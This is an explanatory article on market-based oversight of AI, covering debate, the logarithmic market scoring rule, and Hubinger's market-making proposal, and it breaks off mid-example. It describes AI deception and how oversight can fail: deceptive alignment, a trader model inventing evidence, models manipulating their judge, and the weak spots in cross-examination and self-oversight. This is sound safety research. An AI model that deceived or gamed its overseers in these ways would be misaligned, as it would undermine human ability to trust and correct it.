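# Market-based oversight of AI agents: eliciting accurate judgments through trading, betting and market making

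## What is market-based oversight, and which problem is it meant to solve?

Market-based oversight is a group of proposals for supervising AI systems through trade. AI agents make, challenge and price claims under rules meant to reward accuracy, so that a person or a weaker AI model can rely on a judgment they could not have reached unaided. The reward can be money, points or the reward signal that trains a model. The proposals draw on AI safety research on supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor, and on economics research on using betting markets to collect forecasts. So far, researchers have tested them mostly on small and mid-sized language models from 2024 and 2025, with questions whose answers the researchers already knew.

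### Judging an answer that one cannot check

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a group of people without medical training who want medical advice from a language model, and who are not allowed to ask a clinician or look anything up. The case comes from an earlier proposal by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. The model has memorised far more medical research than any one clinician, but it has also memorised outdated and debunked research and uninformed social media posts. A lay reader cannot tell from an answer which of these it rests on. The group could ask the same question in many ways and accept only the answers that stay the same, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

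AI researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. Bowman and colleagues define it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills relevant to a task. The term goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which was mainly concerned with evaluators' limited time. In its example, a robot cleans an office, and the real objective is how happy the user would be after inspecting the result closely for a few hours. Nobody can spend that long on every training example, so the robot learns from signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. It can score well on these by hiding the mess under the rug. The definition in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also covers weak evaluators other than people, which in practice often means a smaller model.

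At AI companies, the shortage of time to review AI work has come before the shortage of knowledge to judge it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and argues that this volume could overwhelm human review long before the output exceeds expert understanding. The paper also finds no documented case of a frontier AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production. The market proposals chiefly address the shortage of knowledge, though a market with an AI model as its evaluator would also save human time.

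The market proposals grew out of debate, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes as a game. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. For example, when asked where to go on vacation, one agent answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first says that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to assess only the point where this line of argument stops, not every possible destination. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which the paper treats as an empirical question. In the paper's idealised mathematical model, a judge limited to quick checks (computations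 in polynomial time) can settle any problem in the class PSPACE if both sides play perfectly, whereas checking answers directly reaches only NP, a class that appears to be smaller. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes that the original framework assumed an honest debater could simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps, and gives protocols that need only a polynomial number. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) still rates the case for debate as primarily theoretical, with little validation at scale.

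Bowman and colleagues describe market making as a derivative of debate. It still involves arguments and a judge, but only one agent argues, and its reward depends on how far it moves a stated probability. Ordinary betting helps explain why this reward might produce accurate probabilities.

### Prediction markets and honest forecasts

A prediction market lets people trade shares in a claim. A share pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so one can read its price as a probability. Someone who thinks a claim is 70% likely and sees a price of 0.50 expects to gain 0.20 by buying a share, and buying pushes the price up. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes a good prediction market as one that gives agents an incentive to reveal their information truthfully. Designing such a market is therefore a problem in mechanism design, the study of rules under which self-interested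 behaviour produces the result the designer wants.

Such markets have a respectable record with human traders. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) cites markets inside Hewlett-Packard that beat the official sales forecasts 6 times out of 8, and Iowa election markets that came closer than major opinion polls in 451 of 591 comparisons. In each case the sales figures or votes eventually came in, but the people without medical training have no date on which they will learn the answer.

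A lone forecaster has nobody to trade with, but a scoring rule can set its payment based on its forecast and the outcome. The obvious rule, which pays the forecaster the probability it gave to the actual outcome, rewards exaggeration. A forecaster that believes a claim is 70% likely and says so expects to earn 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If it says 100% instead, it expects to earn 0.7.

Under a proper scoring rule an agent expects to earn most by reporting what it believes. The logarithmic rule pays a + b ln(r), where r is the probability that the agent gave to the outcome that occurred, and a and b are constants. For a claim that the agent believes with probability p, a report of r has the expected value

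a + b [p ln(r) + (1 − p) ln(1 − r)].

The derivative of this expression with respect to r is b [p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r)]. It is positive when r is below p, zero at r = p and negative when r is above p, so the best report is p. The proof assumes that the agent cares about its expected payment and has no other stake in the outcome or in what people come to believe. A weather forecaster may fit that description well enough, but an overseer is partly trying to find out whether an AI agent does.

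### The LMSR and one trade

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, combined scoring rules with prediction markets. In his market scoring rule, anyone may replace the current forecast if they agree to pay the old forecast's score and receive the new one's. Each new trader therefore covers what the previous trader is owed, and the sponsor pays only the difference between the scores of the last forecast and the opening one. Hanson noted in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* that the rule works as a market when there are many traders and as a simple scoring rule when there are few. The second case matters for AI oversight because a market among AI agents may well have only one or two traders.

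The logarithmic version, the LMSR, can equally well take the form of a shop that sells shares. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, give the formulas. Let q₁, q₂ and so on be the numbers of shares sold so far in each possible outcome. The cost function is

C(q) = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + …),

and the price of a share in outcome i is

pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + …).

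A buyer who changes the holdings from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). This cost depends only on the starting and final holdings, which *LOPMM* (2026) calls path independence, so splitting an order into small pieces doesn't save money. The prices add up to 1. The constant b sets the depth of the market, so a larger b means it takes more shares to move the price.

When b = 100 and nobody has yet bought shares in a claim, "true" and "false" both cost 0.5 and the cost function is 100 ln 2, or 69.3. A trader who believes the claim with probability 0.7 buys "true" until its price is 0.7. That takes 100 ln(0.7/0.3) = 84.7 shares and raises the cost function to 100 ln(10/3) = 120.4, so the trader pays 51.1. The average share costs about 0.60 because the price climbs during the purchase. If the claim is true, the shares pay 84.7 and the trader gains 33.6, but if it is false, the trader loses the 51.1.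 The trader's expected profit is therefore 0.7 × 33.6 − 0.3 × 51.1, or about 8.2.

Buying less or more would have been worse for the same trader:

| Price at which the trader stops | Shares bought | Cost | Gain if true | Expected profit at a belief of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40.5 | 22.3 | 18.2 | +6.1 |
| 0.7 | 84.7 | 51.1 | 33.6 | +8.2 |
| 0.8 | 138.6 | 91.6 | 47.0 | +5.4 |
| 0.9 | 219.7 | 160.9 | 58.8 | −7.1 |

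This is the scoring rule in another form. Chen and colleagues show that a trader's profit equals the score of the new prices minus the score of the old prices. The trade here fits this, since 100 ln(0.7/0.5) = 33.6 and 100 ln(0.3/0.5) = −51.1.

The operator loses whatever the traders gain as a group. With two outcomes and an opening price of 0.5, this loss approaches but never exceeds 100 ln 2, about 69.3, as traders push the price of the true outcome towards 1. As *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) explains, the bound keeps the operator solvent even if the traders are perfectly informed. An overseer who knows much less than the agents can therefore fix the budget in advance. *LOPMM* also gives the operator's average loss for the case where the closing prices are the right probabilities. It is b times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the closing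 and the opening prices, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The operator thus pays for information in proportion to how much the forecast changed. For the trade above, the average loss is 8.2, which equals the trader's expected profit.

Chen and colleagues state the guarantee of honesty only for a risk-neutral trader that is myopic, meaning it considers only its current trade. A trader that expects to trade again might mislead the others first and profit from their mistake later. For traders who look ahead, truthful reporting is still an equilibrium if their private information is independent given the true outcome. It is doubtful that language models trained on much the same text meet this condition.

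### Two things called a market maker

In many financial markets, traders deal with a market maker, a central party that is always ready to buy or sell and changes its prices in response to trades. The LMSR is an automated market maker that uses a formula to set prices, and no person or model has to take the other side of a bet.

The AI safety literature also uses the term "market maker" for something quite different. In *AI safety via market making* (2020), the researcher Evan Hubinger proposes that one AI model, the market maker, state a probability for a claim and revise it after each argument from a second model, the trader. The two meanings are easy to confuse. *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy gains of up to 10% from such a pair of language models, yet its review of earlier work describes the method as using an automated market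 maker.

The difference matters because the results of the last section depend on the LMSR formula. Under LMSR, each share moves the price by a known amount, and a trader who pushes the price the wrong way can expect a loss. A market-maker model instead changes its price in response to arguments. Its trader buys no shares and stakes nothing of its own, so it has nothing to lose, unlike the buyer above, who stood to lose 51.1. The bound on the operator's loss and the proof of honest trading therefore no longer apply. Accuracy has to be justified in other ways, such as by the chance that a later argument will expose a false one.

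### What the payment depends on

Every market needs a resolution, the step that decides which outcome counts as true and so who gets paid. The proposals differ most in where that decision comes from.

Some markets pay out according to a known outcome. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested such a market using Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) with b = 100. Ten language-model agents, each starting with $100, traded on pairs of answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and the answer key determined who won. Hanson designed the LMSR for this setting, which suits questions whose answers will eventually become known and questions an overseer can occasionally investigate. The theory applies only if the agents trade for profit, and the paper describes its betting rule as a heuristic,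 not the best strategy under the LMSR.

Hubinger's proposal bases rewards on a human judge's later opinion. The market-maker model predicts what the judge will think once the arguments are over, and the trader earns its reward by shifting that prediction. This approach is attractive because it needs no answer key, but it inherits the judge's weaknesses. Hubinger allows that false arguments could convince the human more than true ones. In that case, even a perfectly run market of this type would predict the human's mistake.

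An agent's payment can also depend on another agent's report, for instance on how well the first agent's answer predicts the second agent's. Such a market can run without an answer key or a judge. But if agreement earns money, agents that all repeat the same falsehood will be paid, so the rules must make informed agreement pay more than uninformed agreement.

### When a market counts as oversight

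A market that pools forecasts from well-meaning agents and settles against an answer key may be a good way to combine forecasts, and it lets researchers measure whether a mechanism works. It does not yet help the people with the medical question, who have no answer key and no assurance that the agents mean well. They need a way to settle the market that they can carry out and have reason to trust.

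The payment also has to outweigh whatever else the agents want. Suppose the trader in the example wants the overseer to believe the claim more firmly than the evidence allows. Pushing the price to 0.9 instead of 0.7 turns an expected profit of 8.2 into an expected loss of 7.1, so the deception costs it about 15.4. The trader will deceive if the higher price is worth more than that to it outside the market. An operator can raise the cost tenfold by setting b at 1,000, but this also raises the operator's maximum loss tenfold, to about 693. A market-maker model gives the operator no comparable way to calculate what deception would cost. Bowman and colleagues observe that debate and market making both sometimes give a model reason to present misleading evidence. They consider this useful for testing, since even a normally helpful model will then behave like a capable, misaligned one. For the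 method to work, the judge still has to reach the right verdict after hearing that evidence.

Bowman and colleagues also describe a way to test for this, called sandwiching. It uses tasks on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people apply the oversight method without expert help, and the experts (or, in a simpler version, an answer key) mark the result only at the end. In a first trial, the method was a chat with an unreliable AI assistant. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, the participants beat the assistant's own accuracy by about 10 percentage points and their unaided accuracy by up to 36. The trial was small, with four people's answers to 100 questions in each set, but it suggests useful baselines for a market. A judge should do better with the market than by working alone, accepting the agents' first answer, or having an ordinary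 conversation with one of them, which takes far fewer resources.

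## How does the two-model market-making procedure work?

*AI safety via market making* describes how to train a question-answering model with existing machine-learning methods. Hubinger calls the market-maker model M, the trader Adv and the judge H. M predicts H's final opinion, and Adv earns reward for moving that prediction in either direction. The two models take turns until M's prediction stops changing, and H then reads the arguments and gives an opinion. After many runs, the developer keeps M and discards Adv. Users can then question M alone, and it should answer with the opinion H would hold after seeing all the relevant information.

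### One training run

The simplest version handles yes-or-no claims. Let Q₀ be the claim, and let Qₜ be the claim together with the first t arguments. A run then goes as follows:

1. M reads Qₜ and states a probability pₜ.
2. Adv reads Qₜ, puts any questions it needs to M, and writes an argument xₜ.
3. The argument joins the transcript, which becomes Qₜ₊₁, and the run returns to the first step.
4. Once pₜ has settled, or after a set number of rounds, the judge reads all the arguments and gives a final probability p* for the claim.

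Hubinger first let Adv see only M's current probability. He later also let it query M on other questions, which affects how hard a question the procedure can settle.

Training adjusts each model to reduce a number called its loss. At step t, M's loss is

−p* ln(pₜ) − (1 − p*) ln(1 − pₜ).

This loss is the logarithmic scoring rule with its sign reversed and the judge's final opinion in place of a known outcome, so it is lowest when pₜ equals p*. If M cannot predict which of several opinions the judge will reach, its best report is their average, weighted by how likely each is.

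Adv's loss is

−|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|,

so Adv earns the size of the change that follows its argument. The last argument has no later prediction to compare with, so the developer either uses p* for this purpose or runs M once more.

The following example run uses invented numbers. The claim is that a certain supplement shortens colds, and the judge ends at p* = 0.15.

| Step | M's probability | Argument that Adv then adds | M's loss | Adv's reward |
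|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | In one trial, people who took the supplement recovered a day sooner | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | A much larger trial, which gave half the people a dummy pill, found no difference | 1.64 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.20 | People in the first trial knew whether they were taking the supplement | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.15 | Some users say that they felt better | 0.42 | 0.00 |

Adv presents the weaker trial first because it moves M's prediction by 0.45, from 0.40 to 0.85, while the larger trial would have moved it only from 0.40 to about 0.20. Once the prediction is at 0.85, Adv gets the most reward for bringing up the larger trial. Adv is rewarded for moving the prediction in either direction, so it will argue against its own previous argument whenever that moves the prediction further.

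M's loss is highest at step 1, because it did not predict the reply to the first trial. Even a perfect prediction would have a loss of 0.42, because the judge remains unsure. Training pushes M towards 0.15 at every step, including step 0, before Adv has argued anything. After enough runs on other questions, M may learn that small trials of this kind are often unreliable. Mentioning one will then hardly change its prediction, so Adv's rewards will shrink. Hubinger doubts that Adv would be much use after training, since its target keeps changing as M learns from its arguments.

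His informal description of the procedure differs slightly from the formulas. In the description, Adv looks for the text that would make the judge think something as different as possible from M's prediction, while the formula rewards Adv for changing M's prediction. These goals are equivalent only if M predicts the judge well, which it may not do early in training. Adv could then earn rewards by exploiting M's mistakes about the judge, with arguments that would not change the judge's mind.

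### What a stable price means

Hubinger arrived at the procedure by imagining a trader who can change the odds of the event they are betting on. Shares in an event X cost p for "yes" and 1 − p for "no", and the trader has a budget B that is too small to shift these prices. The trader can also take an action a that changes the probability of X to pₐ. If the action makes X more likely, the trader buys B/p "yes" shares beforehand, and each is then worth pₐ on average. If it makes X less likely, the trader buys B/(1 − p) "no" shares, each worth 1 − pₐ. The expected return is

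B × max(pₐ/p, (1 − pₐ)/(1 − p)).

With $10 and a price of 0.40, an action that raises the probability to 0.85 returns $21.25 on average, while one that lowers it to 0.20 returns $13.33, so the trader prefers the first, as Adv did in the example. One of the two ratios is always at least 1, so a trader who knows what the action will do never expects to lose money.

In an ordinary prediction market, this would be a kind of cheating, like betting that a bridge will open late and then sabotaging the work. But suppose such traders are active and the price has still settled. If some action could move the probability far from the price, a trader could profit by buying shares and then taking that action, and traders who foresaw this would already have moved the price. Hubinger concludes that a stable price is approximately the probability of X after every possible action of this kind, including those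 that nobody has taken.

Hubinger then lets X be what the judge will think, so the actions are arguments. A stable price then estimates what the judge would think after hearing every argument for and against the claim. Hubinger calls this a sort of reflective equilibrium, a view that further argument would not change.

The analogy to a real market is inexact in places. At a price of 0.90, the imagined trader makes a profit of 90% of the budget from a fall of 0.09, but only 10% from a rise of 0.09. Adv's loss rewards the two moves equally, so Adv has less reason to attack an already confident prediction than it would in a real market.

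Hubinger also points out that a real run has a limited number of steps. If M has settled by the end, he argues, no single further argument should move it much, or Adv would have used that argument. This assumes that Adv can find the most persuasive arguments. If Adv misses a decisive objection, M will settle just as it would if no such objection existed. Two observations that persuade only in combination would also have to fit into one argument, because Adv gets no reward for setting up a later one. M could also settle on a false answer for other reasons, or never settle.

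### Buying the truth from a liar

Hubinger found that his approach resembled an older proposal by Katja Grace, *how to buy a truth from a liar*. Grace imagines someone who wants the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether to follow a certain plan, and can buy evidence from a person who has plenty of it. The buyer can check that each piece of evidence is real but cannot tell what the seller is leaving out, so the seller could support either answer by choosing which evidence to show. The buyer cannot pay extra for a true answer because they cannot recognise one.

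Grace's solution is to pay the seller each time the buyer's mind changes within a fixed period. If the seller stops while the buyer still believes the wrong answer, the seller misses a payment, because the remaining evidence would change the buyer's mind once more. A seller who wants to earn the most must therefore leave the buyer with the right conclusion, though perhaps without all the evidence. Grace thinks the argument holds as long as there is some chance that the full evidence would change the buyer's mind. It should work even for questions about what one ought to do, and even if the seller doesn't share or understand the buyer's values.

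The buyer can cheat by listening to everything, privately accepting it and never admitting to a change of mind. Grace suggests that buyers commit in advance to act on their stated belief when the period ends. If no action depends on the question, they can commit to a bet instead. Hubinger's judge has less reason to cheat, since Adv's reward isn't taken from anyone and depends on M's predictions, except possibly at the last step.

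Market making uses the size of each change of mind instead of the number of changes, and M's prediction of the judge instead of the buyer's stated belief. It also drops the assumption, which Grace's argument relies on heavily, that the seller can select evidence but cannot forge it. In Hubinger's basic procedure, Adv can invent a trial, and the only check is the chance that a later argument will expose it.

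Paul Christiano, who helped devise debate, concluded that Grace's scheme would not work. According to Hubinger, Christiano objected that a seller who thinks ahead would split the information into arbitrarily small pieces to collect the most money. Under Adv's loss, small steps in one direction earn no more in total than a single jump, but steps back and forth earn much more. With ten findings for a claim and ten against, a far-sighted Adv could alternate between them and collect a reward at every swing.

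### Looking one step ahead

Hubinger's solution requires Adv to be myopic, meaning that it ignores its own future reward. It should then present, all at once, everything that pushes M in the chosen direction. Gho and colleagues instead describe myopic agents as blind to past information, but Hubinger's Adv reads all the earlier arguments, which it must do to answer them.

Christiano considered the need for a myopic seller fatal, but Hubinger calls it "more of a feature than a bug". He expects almost every approach to need some form of myopia. One of his examples is imitative amplification, in which a model learns to imitate a person who can consult the model. If the model looks ahead, it may learn to answer in ways that make the person easier to imitate. Another example is ordinary reinforcement learning with separate training episodes. An agent that cares about reward beyond the current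 episode may behave well during training so that people deploy it, then pursue other aims. AI safety researchers call this deceptive alignment.

Debate and market making differ in how short-sighted the model has to be. A good debater plans several statements ahead, so debate needs per-episode myopia, where the agent may plan to the end of the current debate but must give no weight to later ones. Market making can use per-step myopia, where Adv doesn't plan beyond the argument it is writing.

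Hubinger suspects that per-step myopia is easier to verify than per-episode myopia. An inspector only has to find out whether the model plans over several steps at all, rather than whether its multi-step planning stops at the end of the episode. Hubinger considers this ease of verification the most important advantage of market making over debate for preventing deception.

The argument is plausible, but it depends on inspection tools that can recognise planning inside a neural network, and Hubinger does not test any. The distinction may also be less clear in practice, because a language model that writes a persuasive paragraph probably plans across many words, and some models reason at length before they answer. An inspector would have to separate the planning that goes into one argument from planning about the next. Rewarding each step separately removes one incentive to look ahead, but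 Hubinger still asks for a separate check on what the model has learned.

### Answers in free text

A model that answers only yes or no, without explanations, has limited use, especially since it will certainly get some answers wrong. Hubinger therefore extends the procedure to questions with any written answer. M now gives a probability to every text that the judge might write as a final answer. Language models already do this by predicting one word or part of a word at a time. If the judge finally writes the answer A, M's loss at step t is

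−ln(the probability that M gave to A after reading Qₜ).

Adv's loss is

−KL(M(Qₜ₊₁) ‖ M(Qₜ)),

where M(Qₜ) is M's whole set of probabilities at step t, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To calculate it, one takes each possible answer, multiplies its new probability by the logarithm of the ratio of new to old, and adds up the results. The divergence is large when the old prediction did a poor job of anticipating the new one.

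This changes which arguments earn Adv the largest reward. Suppose there are two possible answers. If an argument raises the probability of one from 0.01 to 0.50, Adv's reward is 0.5 ln(0.50/0.01) + 0.5 ln(0.50/0.99), or about 1.61. If an argument lowers it from 0.50 to 0.01, the reward is only about 0.64. Under the yes-or-no formula, both rewards would be 0.49. The free-text version thus gives Adv a stronger incentive to find good answers that M gives very low probability. This is probably helpful when there are many possible answers and M assigns most of its probability to a few.

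After training, M can write its own answers by sampling from its predicted distribution. These should resemble what the judge would write after hearing all the arguments.

### Questioning an earlier Adv

Hubinger borrows cross-examination from debate to deal with invented evidence. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the idea in *Writeup*, which covers research at OpenAI in late 2019 on how non-expert evaluators could get correct answers from experts. In the form of debate that Hubinger starts from, debaters can question earlier versions of their opponent and look for deception with transparency tools, which reveal some of a model's internal workings.

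In market making, each argument comes with a saved copy of the version of Adv that wrote it. Suppose that, in the example above, Adv invents a third trial and M moves from 0.15 to 0.70. At the next step, Adv can query the saved copy twice about where the trial took place, using different wording, and show that the two answers conflict. It can also inspect the copy for signs that the claim was a deliberate lie. Either kind of evidence should lead the judge to disregard the invented trial, so M should return to about 0.15 and Adv should earn about 0.55 for exposing the lie.

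Adv also earned 0.55 for the lie, and the procedure doesn't take this reward back. Adv stops earning reward for such lies only once M has learned that they are always exposed and so ignores them from the start. M therefore has to be trained on many exposed lies, and the method deters only the kinds of lie that Adv can expose. Hubinger hopes that Adv will be able to expose every kind.

### Using M to oversee both models

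Cross-examination does nothing to keep M honest, and M is the model that people will use. Even a model that only makes predictions can influence what it predicts. If people consult M before forming an opinion, a far-sighted M could reduce its loss by giving answers that make their opinions easier to predict. Hubinger wants M to predict as if its answer had no such effect.

He therefore adds a second term to M's loss. Let Amp(M)(Q) stand for the judge's answer to a question Q when the judge can consult M. The extra term is

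Amp(M)("What is the probability that M(Qₜ) is non-myopic?").

If the judge's answer were 0.3, the loss of 0.42 in the last row of the example would rise to 0.72. Adv gets a similar term, based on the same question about Adv, so the judge uses M to oversee both models. As M gets better at predicting the judge's considered opinions, it should also get better at helping with this oversight, provided that its training includes many relevant questions.

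The check is circular because the judge relies on M for help in deciding whether M can be trusted, and an M that was already deceptive could give misleading help. Hubinger intends the check to catch and penalise far-sighted behaviour when it first appears, before M becomes deceptive. Its success therefore depends largely on how early the judge can spot the signs, and the post includes no estimate of this.

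### What Hubinger claims over debate

In the debate game of Irving and colleagues, the judge hears arguments for at most two answers. Hubinger argues that market making should take every potentially convincing position into account, because Adv can bring up a third or fourth answer whenever doing so would change M's prediction. He concludes that the result should be closer to the judge's reflective equilibrium, and that market making is at least as good as debate in this respect. The advantage is clearest for open questions, because two debaters can already cover both sides of a yes-or-no claim.

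Hubinger also describes drawbacks. The developer has to keep two different models from going wrong, whereas debate involves only one. An independent overseer is useful, but debate could have one too. The finished system answers questions and doesn't act in the world, though he thinks this would be enough if the main uses of advanced AI are intellectual work, such as helping executives or AI researchers.

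His most serious concession is that false arguments may persuade the judge best, as they may in debate. Suppose the judge in the example trusts personal stories more than clinical trials. Adv's last argument, that some users felt better, might then move the judge to 0.90 and keep them there whatever else they heard. M's prediction would settle at 0.90, just as it did at 0.15. Cross-examination wouldn't help, because the stories may be genuine.

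Hubinger called for experiments to test whether this kind of training improves on an ordinary language model. *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, a 2024 course project by Holmes, showed that openly available language models could act as agents in the procedure. The project had not yet implemented the reinforcement-learning and backpropagation steps that would train the models.

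## Would the procedure settle on true answers, and on how hard a question?

Hubinger expected market making to do at least as well as debate. Commenters on *AI safety via market making* doubted that the procedure could handle questions as hard as debate can, and that training would ever make M settle on the truth. Most of the objections came from one reader, who was reviewing the post for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. Hubinger changed his design in response to the first objection and left some of the later ones unresolved.

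### Adding up a long list

The reviewer first argued that a judge in debate only has to say which of two arguments is better, while a judge in market making has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments in the transcript, with no reason to trust the model that wrote them.

The reviewer compared market making to NP, because Adv needs a proof that fits in the transcript, and debate to PSPACE. These are classes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory they take to solve. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" has a proof that is quick to check, such as whether a school can timetable its classes without a clash, where the proof is a timetable that works. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, such as whether the first player in certain board games can force a win. A full proof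 of that may have to cover far more lines of play than anyone could read.

The reviewer's example is a list of N numbers and a judge who can add only two at a time. Suppose the numbers are 3, 9, 4, 1, 7, 2, 8 and 6, which add up to 40, and a dishonest debater claims the total is 45. The debater has to give a sum for each half of the list, and says 17 and 28. The opponent disputes the 28, so the debater splits it into 9 (for 7 and 2) and 19 (for 8 and 6). The opponent disputes the 19. The debater now has to lie about a single number, perhaps by claiming that the last one is 11, and the judge can see that it is 6.

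Three splits were enough for eight numbers, and ten would be enough for 1,000, so the length of a debate about N numbers grows with log N. In market making, the judge cannot accept Adv's claim about the sum of half the list without proof, so Adv has to show every addition, which takes seven arguments for eight numbers and 999 for 1,000. With transcripts of equal length, market making could therefore answer only easier questions than debate could, and with longer transcripts it would take more compute to train.

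### Quoting M's own predictions

Hubinger replied that Adv could settle the sum with one argument if it could quote M's predictions on other questions. This is why he gave Adv the ability to query M. In his solution, the judge decides in advance to listen to only two kinds of argument:

1. The sum of a list with one number in it is that number.
2. The sum of a longer list is z, because M's most likely answer for the first half is x, its most likely answer for the second half is y, and x + y = z.

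He then asks what M must predict if Adv cannot exploit it, meaning no argument the judge would accept can change M's prediction. If M were wrong about a list with one number, Adv could use the first argument against it, so M must be right about all such lists. Now suppose M is right about every list with fewer than n numbers. For a list of n numbers, x and y are then correct and the judge can check that they add to z, so the only argument the judge will accept leads to the right sum. If M predicted anything else, Adv could profit by making that argument. M must therefore be right about lists of n numbers too, and by induction about lists of any length.

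For the eight numbers above, Adv would only have to point out that M predicts 17 and 23 for the two halves. A fully trained M would already have answered 40.

M still has to learn the additions in training, though. Halving a list of eight numbers until only single numbers remain produces 14 shorter lists, and a list of 1,024 produces 2,046. Another commenter objected that M will sometimes be wrong and has probably made a mistake somewhere in a long chain, so training may not reward the correct answer. If M had an independent 1% chance of error on each shorter list, it would get all 14 right about 87% of the time, but all 2,046 only about once in a billion. Hubinger answered that his proof concerns the limit of training on arbitrarily large amounts of data. The proof therefore gives no guarantee for M when the training data is finite.

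### From sums to every computable question

Hubinger extended the claim to R, the class of yes-or-no problems that some computer program can always answer correctly, given enough time and memory. His follow-up post, *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), gives the full argument and treats the judge as able to do any polynomial-time computation. A proposal reaches a class of problems if, for each problem in it, the judge has some strategy under which every optimal M answers correctly. The judge still can't verify M's answers, and knows only that an optimal M would be right.

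The proof for R follows a running program instead of halving a list. Adv argues that the program will answer "yes" because its next step leads to a certain state, and M predicts "yes" from that state. The judge checks only that step. M must be right when the program is one step from finishing, so it must also be right when the program is two steps from finishing, and so on back to the start.

A program may use more memory than the judge can read, so this version relies on pointers, references to stored text that the judge can follow a little at a time. Without pointers, the judge has to ask about one memory cell at one step of the program, and Hubinger's proof covers only problems in EXP.

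| Procedure | Class it reaches with optimal models | What the class contains |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | PSPACE | Problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory |
| Market making | EXP | Problems solvable in exponential time |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | Problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that take exponential time to check |
| Market making with pointers | R | All problems that some program can always answer |

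These are lower bounds, so a better proof can place a procedure in a higher class, as soon happened with imitative amplification. Hubinger had placed it in PSPACE, but six days later *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020) moved it to EXP with almost the same strategy as for market making. (HCH is an imagined tree of people who can each pass questions on to others.) Much of the extra power therefore seems to come from letting the judge rely on M's answers to other questions, and little of it from having a trader. One commenter thought that debate could also reach R under an equally strong assumption. Hubinger had tried a similar induction for debate, but it failed because the guarantee covers only trees of argument that the judge can assess.

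A commenter on the follow-up post argued that no physical machine will solve problems outside P, the class solvable in polynomial time. The safety arguments describe optimal models that would solve such problems, so on this view they don't establish the safety of any model that people could train. For debate, this reasoning relies on the unproved assumption that PSPACE is larger than P. It needs no such assumption for market making, because EXP has been proved to be larger than P.

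Hubinger accepted that conclusions about optimal models may not apply to real ones, but he concluded that researchers need further guarantees for suboptimal models. Another participant defended the theorems as a kind of sanity check, similar to proofs that a reinforcement learning method works under ideal conditions. The comparison is reasonable, but the ideal conditions here include a judge who ignores every argument outside a short approved list.

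### Arguments that run in a circle

The reviewer also objected that the judge now has to trust M on questions that the judge cannot check. Many of M's answers will be wrong early in training, and if Adv quotes one of them, the judge's verdict may train M towards another mistake. This problem is mostly absent for sums, because each claim rests on claims about shorter lists, down to single numbers that the judge can see.

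An argument can rest on a claim that is no simpler than its conclusion. For example, M might predict both "8 − 5 = 2" and "2 + 5 = 8", which are false. Adv can support either equation by quoting M's answer to the other, and both steps are valid algebra. The reviewer imagines much longer equations, where the judge can check the rearrangement but not the result. Such a judge would accept both claims, so M would have predicted the judge perfectly and would have no incentive to change its predictions.

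The same could happen with the question of whether the supplement shortens colds. Adv could use two claims to support each other, even though neither is a smaller version of the other. It could argue that the supplement works because a certain trial was reliable, and that the trial was reliable because it found what one would expect if the supplement works.

Hubinger believed that, for anything computable, the judge could at least in theory insist on arguments that lead to smaller claims. The reviewer replied that no judge would manage this in practice, and compared Hubinger's view to the idea that a person could in theory write down a reward that captures everything they want.

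The reviewer saw a possible way out. There are many ways to argue for a true claim, and they are unlikely to all fail in the same way, so another argument may break the circle. For instance, Adv could point out that M predicts 5 + 3 = 8, so 8 − 5 must be 3. If the judge accepted this, M's prediction would move and Adv would earn a reward.

But the judge would then have two arguments of exactly the same form and need a reason to prefer the second. Another commenter suggested that a judge who understands the training would trust M's answers to simpler questions more, since a half-trained M is more likely to get those right. Correct answers would then spread from simple questions to harder ones. The commenter conceded that this is much less natural when no question is obviously simpler than another. The reviewer said that had been the main point all along. Hubinger and the reviewer both wanted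 to see experiments.

Debate may have an advantage here, because a debater can trace the opponent's reasons and show that they lead back to the original claim, as long as the circle is short enough to fit in the debate. Imitative amplification is as vulnerable to circular reasoning as market making. In the reviewer's example, someone who has to find 100 + 100 asks a second person for 2 × 100, who asks a third for 100 + 100. The third person guesses 150, and the other two pass that guess back as the answer. A longer chain would give the same result.

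### A trader that reveals one coin at a time

Even without circles, Adv may have no incentive to let M settle. In another of the reviewer's examples, N coins lie on a table. M and Adv can see them all, but each argument shows the judge only one. At the end, the judge estimates the total number of heads by counting those they have seen and adding half the number of unseen coins, which is sensible if Adv chose at random which coins to show.

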